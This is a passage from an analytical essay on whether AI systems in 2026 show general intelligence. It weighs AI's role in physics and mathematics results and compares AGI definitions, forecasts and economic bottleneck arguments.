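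Defenders of the breadth view can best reply by pointing to performance on new tasks. The 55 evaluation games are not public, so Astra could not simply have learned their solutions from the internet. It had to explore each game, work out the goal and make a plan. During play it wrote its own compact notation for the objects, the rules and its planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it built programs for a maze game, then added rules for fighting and for guards that move as it encountered them, which a fixed set of memorized answers would not allow.

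This is strong evidence that Astra does more than retrieve stored answers, but weaker evidence that it could learn anything a person can. The format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public for months, and practice on similar games could have taught a model how to explore a grid and test a rule. The model would then have a real ability to learn, but possibly only in games of this kind. A fairer test of generality would use a type of task that appeared only after the model's training had ended and did not closely resemble earlier tasks. *Slay the Spire 2*, a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomly generated challenge, meets only the first condition, because the original game is well known.

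The reply also partly supports the synthesis view, because Astra did well by finding a small set of rules that explained what it saw, which is explanation on a small scale. But the rules in ARC-AGI-3 are fixed, every game has a definite goal, and a designer knows the answer. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI and is considering how a future test could measure open-ended innovation.

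## The record of AI in mathematics and physics

In 2026, AI systems helped answer research questions that nobody had answered before, so they could not have found the answers in their training data. But people also worked on most of these discoveries, and the AI's share is not always obvious. It depends on who chose the question, who supplied the principles, who did the derivation and who checked it.

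### Solutions, equations and frameworks

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A is a new solution or capability within a known theory, such as a prediction or a device. Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity. A discovery can fall between categories. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole is technically one solution of Einstein's equations, which puts it near category A, but it changed how physicists understood the whole theory.

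AI has produced examples of categories A and B. AlphaFold's protein structures are in A, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter is in B. The formula came from symbolic regression, in which a program searches for an equation that fits the data. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery in category C.

They also argue that AI for physics has developed in the opposite direction from human physics. Mayan astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without any law of motion. Kepler later found equations, and Newton found principles from which the equations follow. In AI, early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit equations, whereas the best-known recent systems only predict. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, forecasts from patterns in past data and contains no stated law of how air moves.

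Shalyt and colleagues think this matters because a system without a stated theory gives scientists nothing to reject. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could eventually ask whether Newton's law was wrong, but if a neural network mispredicts an orbit, its developers can only retrain it.

As they acknowledge, the trend they describe comes from what developers have chosen to build. It may not tell us much about what AI can do. They also accept that protein folding may have no short law. Their own examples for category B include formulas that language models found for particle collisions, and these formulas are as explicit as Kepler's laws. The claim therefore fits AlphaFold and GraphCast better than it fits the physics that language models produced in 2026.

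### Gluons, gravitons and a lattice

One of those formulas concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force inside atomic nuclei. To predict how particles scatter, physicists calculate an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. A gluon can spin in either of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. Physicists had long assumed that, in the simplest kind of calculation, the amplitude for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons is zero. A February 2026 preprint, "Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero", describes conditions under which it is not zero.

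*Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes how physicists and AI models divided the work on a problem. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger chose one that he could state clearly but that he and his collaborators had been unable to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available model, proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal OpenAI model then proved it in a 12-hour run. The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

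The proposed answer was a real contribution because the physicists had not found it themselves. Strominger thought they might have found a trick the next day or never found one. But the theory of gluons was decades old, and a person had found the gap in it. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. The result belongs to category B in the scheme of Shalyt and colleagues.

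OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports a March follow-up that extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. According to Latent Space, the team asked ChatGPT to repeat the gluon paper's research for gravitons, and it produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day. This is transfer between closely related problems, with the gluon paper as a worked example.

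Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, used AI on a problem outside his usual field. His October 2026 preprint, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, concerns the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Physicists can define the strong force precisely by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, but this method is difficult to apply to the weak force. In 1998 Martin Lüscher solved the problem for a simpler kind of force, similar to electromagnetism.

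Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's solution and revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. He describes the resulting proof as led by Astra. He and his colleagues proposed tests, including a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Astra carried out the tests, so the same model did much of the derivation and checking, although Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote the code.

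The result is still far from a full definition of the theory. Few researchers had pursued Lüscher's approach in the past 25 years. Astra removes the obstacle if others gave it up because the work was too laborious, but faster derivation won't help if they gave it up because the approach leads nowhere.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The most impressive results came from mathematics, where questions are often precise enough for a machine to work on alone. Paul Erdős asked how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart, and believed he knew essentially the best arrangement. By July 2026 an internal OpenAI model had found a better one. Shalyt and colleagues note that the model's argument combined techniques from two fields of mathematics.

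The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped verify the proof, calling it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously up to then. But it also reports that a mathematician later got the public model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find the same result, so the discovery may have owed as much to trying many problems as to a more capable model. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and has a 0.5 per cent chance of solving each, it should expect to solve five, and the public usually won't see the 995 failures.

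On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is to establish whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can break down. OpenAI chose a famous question that other people were close to answering. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI applied its model to the prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

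Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. If the goal is understanding, people still have to explain the proof that the AI produced.

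OpenAI had also released a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the written paper do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but people still have to check that the code states the intended problem. Checking the code in Lean also does not reveal errors in a separate written argument.

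OpenAI released more than 700 further papers on 6 October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without one could contain errors. On 26 October it announced three more major results. It released the AI's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating a thin needle and a disproof of a long-standing hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong and weak forces, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who released it about a month later.

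That announcement also promised "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics" (quoted in Woit, 2026, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*). The Standard Model covers all the known particles and every force except gravity. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the material contains no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and so does not describe the Standard Model. He also points out that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code matches the written claims, and that the assessments of the parts beyond pure Yang–Mills theory are highly incomplete. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the unified model, SU(5), in 1974, so OpenAI's system did not come up with that unification even if the proof holds.

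### The Riemann hypothesis

Hassabis had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture too deep for today's AI to invent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. OpenAI's October papers had included a related but weaker result.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several Lean checkers had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Before the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford had said the proof was 98 to 99 per cent likely to be correct, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He cautioned that the checks also had to establish that the code proved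 the intended hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the announcement in which Alpöge described the collaboration. Alpöge chose to combine two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he identified the setting where the combination might work. Claude then took the work much further than he had. Their argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that a weighted count of the primes up to X needed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

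This is the best evidence in the record that AI can do more than routine derivation, because choosing that length was an important idea in the proof. But the evidence for who contributed what is mainly the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. He says he chose the ideas to combine.

Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between areas. If this proof opens a new area, it would meet the standard Wolf set for mathematics. Nobody can tell yet, because mathematicians are only beginning to extract the argument from the code. Brian Conrad, who supervised the author of a rival, incomplete proof written without AI, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it.

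### A proposal for quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, on the problem that the imagined physics system solved. He gives his affiliation as Stanford University, but thanks his "OpenAI colleagues" and acknowledges OpenAI for the computing. He writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens, roughly as much text as 3,000 long books.

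Physicists usually try to combine gravity with quantum mechanics by starting from a fixed spacetime and adding small ripples, whose smallest units are gravitons. This method works for weak gravity at low energies. At higher precision, the calculations produce infinities that physicists cannot remove by measuring a limited number of constants. Chandrasekaran does not start from a fixed spacetime.

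He begins with a finite region called a causal diamond. Suppose two events happen at the same place in flat, empty space, two seconds apart. Light from the first spreads outwards for one second and reaches a sphere with a radius of about 300,000 kilometres. Light that leaves this sphere inwards at that moment arrives at the second event. The two paths of light enclose the diamond. In the preprint, the surfaces they trace out are called null cones, and the sphere where they meet is called the corner. The construction then has four main steps:

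1. *Remove the constraints.* Einstein's equations restrict the possible starting states of gravity, much as a circular wire restricts the position of a bead. The bead's two coordinates depend on each other, so one angle describes its position better. Chandrasekaran solves the restrictions on the null cones and keeps only the independent variables, which describe gravitational waves and the corner.
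2. *Make the variables quantum.* Each variable q and its matching momentum p become operators that satisfy qp − pq = iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Physicists have used this recipe since the 1920s.
3. *Define a clock.* With no fixed spacetime, there is no outside time to refer to. The clock reading is the distance along a ray of light, on a scale set near the diamond's earliest point, from there to the corner.
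4. *Join the diamonds.* To describe a larger region, he matches the fields where two diamonds meet and adds up the contributions of all the possible states on their shared boundary.

His main claim is that each of these sums is finite. As a test, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear on a null cone. The full calculation gives a finite answer. If he first expands it in powers of Newton's constant G, as the usual method does, he gets an infinity. A simpler integral shows how this can happen:

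∫ dx / [x(1 + Gx)], from x = 1 to infinity, = ln(1 + 1/G)

With G = 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But if the expression is expanded in powers of G before integrating, the first term is 1/x, and its integral from 1 to infinity is infinite. This infinity comes from the expansion, since the original quantity is finite.

A second claim is that a large diamond with a maximum size has only finitely many independent quantum states. Gravitational waves distort a bundle of light rays, which raises the clock reading when the rays reach a corner of the same area. Limiting the clock reading therefore also limits how much gravitational radiation the diamond can hold. Chandrasekaran shows that a diamond of limited size still has infinitely many states in a two-dimensional toy theory with no gravitational waves.

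From the count of states he derives the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states look the same from outside:

S = A / (4Għ)

Here A is the area of the horizon, and the units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. He also obtains a small correction for large black holes that matches an earlier result of Ashoke Sen. Finally, when quantum effects are small, he recovers

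R_ab − ½ R g_ab + Λ g_ab = 0

This is Einstein's equation with a cosmological constant Λ and the matter term set to zero. The four-dimensional theory describes gravity in a vacuum, with no atoms, light or stars.

These results give little reason to prefer the preprint's theory to others that also produce them. Any quantum theory of gravity has to reproduce Einstein's equations or be ruled out, and researchers in string theory and loop quantum gravity have also derived the entropy formula, at least for some black holes. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the preprint offers nothing measurable today. It also reports that the argument for the existence of states inside the diamond relies on a step described in a footnote as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven.

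### The reception of the preprint

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the work does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also gave the paper to Claude, which listed more than ten problems. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports both details in *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Xataka points out that Oppenheim defends a rival theory, which gives him a stake but does not make him wrong.

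The Russian technology site iXBT summarises more specific objections from an unnamed critic. General relativity holds in any coordinates, and a quantum version has to keep this symmetry. The critic says that the preprint takes the symmetry as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory can satisfy all the preprint's axioms at once. The critic also says that solving the constraints first may not determine a unique quantum theory.

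Uniqueness is difficult because the order in which q and p are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics. For example, the classical q²p² could become ½(q²p² + p²q²) or qp²q, which differ by ħ². Chandrasekaran uses a standard rule for choosing the order, but the classical theory does not require that rule. He checks his theory against Einstein's equations only up to the first quantum correction, which is proportional to ħ, so the check would not detect an error proportional to ħ².

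Woit dismissed the preprint without a technical objection. A commenter under *The Shepherds Release the Flock* wrote that the paper seemed clearly written and that its introduction explained the main ideas. Woit replied that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail and that OpenAI had a record of misleading claims about physics, and asked, "Why waste any time on this?" Most such claims do fail, so this is a sensible way to decide what to read, but it is not evidence of a mistake in the preprint.

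The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable. According to Rzeczpospolita, he observed that the paper contains an enormous amount of material that would have taken years to produce before AI. He was commenting on the quantity of work, which could be impressive even if the theory fails. By the end of November, no independent expert had confirmed the main results. Lean could check some of the derivations if someone translated them into its language, but it could not check whether the theory describes nature correctly.

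The preprint doesn't specify which calculations Astra did or whether it suggested any of the main ideas. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran said in an October talk about a different paper that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments. If he worked the same way on this preprint, he came up with the principles himself. Many of the ingredients also come from earlier papers, including the independent variables on null cones and the rules for combining operations in time. So even if the theory is correct, Astra's role falls short of the case Altman put to Deutsch, in which the model had chosen the problem and could explain its choice.

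### Set problems and open research

Astra does extremely well when physicists supply a precise problem. After review, it received credit for 49 of the 50 unpublished physics problems in TheoPhysEval. The physicist John Sous expects such results from AI on well-defined problems, however hard. But whoever writes such a problem has already decided what is worth asking, which quantities matter and what would count as an answer.

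Results are worse when the system has to make more of these decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the research was in machine learning, not physics. Still, the study distinguishes carrying out research from producing a paper that experts accept, and the agents could do only the first.

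### Deriving, combining and choosing

The table compares the main cases as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Result | Who chose the question | Source of the main ideas | Who did the derivation | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon amplitudes | Strominger | Established theory; GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer | An internal OpenAI model | The human authors, by hand |
| Lattice fermions | Craig | Lüscher's method and Craig's extension | Mostly Astra | Astra ran tests that Craig's team proposed |
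| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, from a public list | Disputed | An internal OpenAI model | Lean; mathematicians believe it is correct |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, with important ideas from Claude | Mostly Claude | Independent mathematicians, using Lean |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Earlier papers and, probably, Chandrasekaran | Chandrasekaran and Astra | No independent confirmation |

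The evidence is strongest for derivation. AI systems have produced long arguments that experts could not, and in the best cases a computer has checked every step. General-purpose language models did much of this work. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude and Astra can also write emails and edit spreadsheets, whereas AlphaFold can only predict protein structures. This counts against the idea that advanced reasoning in physics requires a specialized system, although it does not show that the same models could run an office for a month.

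There is also good evidence that AI can combine known results. In the Erdős result, the model combined techniques from two fields without a person telling it which to use. This was an exception to the pattern in the AInstein tests of 2025, where models tended to miss solutions from a distant field. The Riemann proof is a more important example, but the AI worked less independently, since Alpöge chose the ideas to combine. Combining ideas in a proof also differs from the kind of unification Newton's theory achieved, because a proof can use two fields to answer one question without reducing them to a smaller set of shared principles.

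Nobody has shown that an AI system chose a successful new principle. As a possible explanation, Shalyt and colleagues argue that a system can easily generate new ideas but must also judge which ones are worth years of work. Good physicists have an intuition for this but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also favours answers that sound plausible to people in the field, and revolutionary ideas often sound implausible to them.

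However, the lack of examples is weak evidence that AI cannot do it, because in all of the main cases people chose the questions. Asking a system to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not show whether it would have chosen a better question itself. To test that, researchers would have to let a system choose its own research problems, record every choice before the results were known, and count failures as well as successes.

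## What each view predicts for advanced AI

On the synthesis view, an AI that has never chosen a successful new principle may lack the essential ability, however well it does other work such as spreadsheets. On the breadth view, choosing principles is just one of the tasks AI is weaker at. The two views also differ on how AGI would arrive and what it would change first.

### Predictions before forecasts

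If the synthesis view is right, a model can learn one job after another from examples without bringing AGI any closer, because none of those jobs requires the missing ability to create explanations. Trends in test scores also cannot predict when AGI will arrive. Deutsch expects a sudden jump that depends on a new idea, and improvement at office work doesn't show when someone will have that idea. Once a system has the ability, the first large effects should appear in science, where good theories are scarce, and in several sciences at about the same time, since the ability would not be limited to one subject.

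If the breadth view is right, AGI will arrive gradually. A system might do 30 per cent of office tasks well, then 50, then 80, while people argue about what share counts as AGI. Most people work outside research, so the effects should appear first in employment and output. Better memory, more training and fewer mistakes could be enough, without a conceptual breakthrough, and people can forecast progress by extending present trends.

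AI Futures' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) takes this second approach. Part of its forecast starts from coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and extends the trend to the point where AI could take over the coding. It estimates that progress has been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Someone who holds the synthesis view could accept every number in the forecast and still deny that it has any bearing on AGI.

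Each set of predictions also depends on assumptions that are not part of the definition. Employment can lag behind ability because law or custom may keep people in jobs that a machine could do. Slow experiments may hold back science even after machines produce new theories. Someone could also define AGI by the ability to do paid work and agree with Deutsch that unfamiliar work requires new explanations. That person would expect AI's competence to grow until the jobs stopped resembling its training data, and then to stall.

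### How definitions move the dates

Hassabis sets an unusually high bar for AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that an AGI would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did, and also have physical skills such as playing sport. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes these remarks and contrasts his January forecast of AGI in five to ten years with one he gave a few months later, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In October he shortened the forecast to two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which would mean 2028 or 2029.

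He still defines AGI by the full range of human cognition, so the change does not come from a weaker definition. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his confidence to progress with autonomous agents. It also reports that he admitted using some urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Better agents are good evidence of progress towards the everyday competence his definition requires, but weaker evidence that a machine will soon match Einstein. Marcus shares the definition but does not expect AGI this decade.

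The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of specialists, defines AGI by performance in occupations. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, give 2047.

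The 2050 median is conditional, so the unconditional median is later. Taken at face value, the figures imply a 40 per cent probability (0.8 × 0.5) that the panel will agree by 2050. That probability reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8), which happens between 2050 and 2065.

The definition based on jobs covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it includes research in theoretical physics. But a system could meet it without doing a tenth of a physicist's tasks, and those might include proposing new principles. The limit on cost also excludes some capable systems. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about 26 times what ARC Prize paid people to play them.

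The same experts expect large effects well before 2050. On average, they give a 70 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This is what we would expect if change is gradual, with AI transforming society before people agree that AGI has arrived.

One of two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, concerns a "weakly general" AI, which must do what a typical college graduate can easily do. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, its tasks include solving the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works.

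The other question concerns the "first general AI". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the question's wording, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. Longterm Wiki lists the remaining requirements as robotic skills and high scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that this definition is too strict because it includes robotics, and too lenient because it requires neither long projects nor new scientific ideas.

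In late October 2026, the median dates were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. A saved copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) shows that they had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033 a year earlier. The first date hardly moved in a year of rapid progress, possibly because the question requires someone to test a system and announce the result, which might happen well after a capable system exists.

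| Forecast | Must it produce new theories? | Must it have physical skills? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | No | September 2027 |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | No | Yes | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Not necessarily | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

Hassabis's definition is the hardest to meet, but his date is the second earliest, so the forecasters must also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The effect of wording is clearer when the same people answer two questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The respondents gave only a 20 per cent chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2079. Since occupations are made up of tasks,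 some respondents may have expected people to keep certain jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, and others may have been inconsistent.

### Where the gains would come from

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an AI that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). Because developers could copy such a system, the number of researchers could grow very quickly, and their discoveries could pay for more computers to run them on. Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about AGI, and he pointed out that something narrower than a human mind might be enough. But research includes ordering equipment, managing projects and noticing when an instrument has failed, so PASTA would need many of the imagined office system's skills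 as well as the physics system's.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects them to do 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten years. But he lists obstacles that intelligence alone cannot overcome. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws impose limits, and data may be missing. He observes that particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them.

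Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. On this timeline, AI does research at the highest level before it does most office work.

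Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, expect companies to earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research and development (R&D), partly because the American economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they also argue that R&D has contributed less to growth than people assume. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute roughly a fifth of that growth (about 0.4 percentage points) to R&D and about half to workers having more equipment and other capital.

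They also argue that ordinary jobs will be easier to automate. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and using microscopes. They reason that by the time AI can do all 14, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

The figure of a fifth depends on the accounting method. In standard growth theory, companies keep adding equipment largely because better technology makes it worth buying. If we credit technology with that investment, R&D accounts for 0.4 of the 0.8 percentage points that come from productivity improvements, or about half of growth. Even then, Erdil and Barnett would have a good argument about which jobs AI will do first. National output also measures some benefits badly, since a cure for a disease can be worth far more to patients than its price.

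Their argument about timing fits laboratory science better than mathematics. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In 2026, AI systems helped produce apparent solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, while field studies of ordinary work found much smaller gains than the test scores suggested. But mathematicians don't need to do laboratory work such as preparing tissue samples, so early success in mathematics doesn't show that medicine will follow soon.

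Although Barnett and Erdil agree about where the value lies, Barnett expects AI to transform growth in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. They disagree about whether agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, is much harder to build than specialised skill.

### The bottleneck formula

As with the software releases, if AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest limits the gain. Let p be the share of the original time that AI accelerates and s the factor by which it accelerates that share. Then

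speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the parts of a process that are not accelerated limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which theorising takes 20. If an AI theorises ten times as fast, the project takes 82 weeks (80 + 2), a speed-up of 1.22. Even if theorising took no time, the project would take 80 weeks, a speed-up of 1.25. A less brilliant system that makes every part of the project twice as fast finishes in 50 weeks, a speed-up of 2.

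Amodei forecasts a century's work in biology in ten years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, this requires p to be at least 0.9, even if s is infinite. If the 14 tasks of medical scientists took equal time, an AI limited to the six reasoning tasks could speed up the work by at most 14/8, or 1.75 times. Amodei assumes no such limit and expects AI to design experiments and direct the people or robots that carry them out, which again requires breadth.

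### Theories that save experiments

The formula treats the amount of experimental work as fixed, but a better theory can reduce it. Suppose the other 80 weeks of the project consist of eight ten-week experiments, each testing one possible explanation. If a better theory rules out six explanations in advance, only 20 weeks of experiments remain. With instant theorising, the whole project then takes 20 weeks, and the speed-up is 5 instead of 1.25.

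Le Verrier saved astronomers work in this way when he calculated where to look for Neptune. A theory that led to more effective drugs could similarly shorten clinical trials, even if patients responded no faster, because each trial would need fewer patients. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/(size of the drug's effect)², so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

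Economists measure this kind of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The bottleneck formula is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. A standard economic formula then gives the following maximum speed-ups from unlimited thinking:

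| Elasticity | Thinking is 20% of the work | Thinking is 50% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1 or more | No maximum | No maximum |

A small change in the elasticity greatly changes the result, and nobody has a good estimate of it for research. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this even for AI research, where experiments mostly require computers.

A system can also reduce the need for experiments without finding a theory. Mint reports that AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured. It does this without a short law of protein folding, and it learned from structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. So even if AI greatly reduces the need for experiments, that won't show that it can find unifying theories, which is the ability that matters on the synthesis view.

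### How much a mind could infer from little data

Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about experiments. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He thinks people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see.

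To choose between two theories, an observer needs data on which their predictions differ. A single frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes about 7.4 million bits, compared with 1,250 for general relativity in the invented figures used earlier for Mercury. But nearly all the frame's bits describe things like the colour of the apple.

Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict almost the same motion for a falling apple. In a video at 30 frames a second, an apple that starts to fall in the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Relativistic corrections at the Earth's surface are roughly one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. A pixel might cover a millimetre, so the video would not show the difference.

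In the earlier figures, Newton's rules took 350 bits, 900 fewer than general relativity. An ideal predictor like AIXI would therefore favour Newton by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, even after the third frame. General relativity would be among the theories it considered, along with an enormous number of false ones. Yudkowsky claims only that the system would consider general relativity, so this doesn't refute him, but considering a theory falls far short of knowing that it is true.

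Einstein's example gives Yudkowsky some support, since Einstein had few anomalies to go on. But Einstein started with the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism, which summarised centuries of experiments, and a mind with only three video frames of an apple would not have those laws.

The same difficulty affects quantum gravity. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 points out that people have already built several detailed theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack experiments to choose between them. The November preprint written with Astra adds another candidate. He would not call a theory testable if the only decisive test needed an accelerator as wide as the Earth's orbit. But he expects AI to help by discarding inconsistent theories and working out which existing instruments could distinguish the rest.

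### Observations that would distinguish the views

If AI systems prove more assigned problems or score higher on familiar office tasks, that would do little to settle which view is right, because the breadth view expects both results and the synthesis view allows both to happen without AGI.

| Observation | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Models get steadily better at unfamiliar jobs, with no new kind of design | The prediction that AGI arrives by degrees | The prediction that AGI needs a breakthrough |
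| Models master familiar jobs but keep failing at unfamiliar ones | The claim that an essential ability is missing | The claim that more training is enough |
| Confirmed discoveries multiply in several laboratory sciences while ordinary work changes little | The prediction that science changes first | Erdil and Barnett's order |
| Employment and output change greatly before laboratory science speeds up | Erdil and Barnett's order | The prediction that science changes first |

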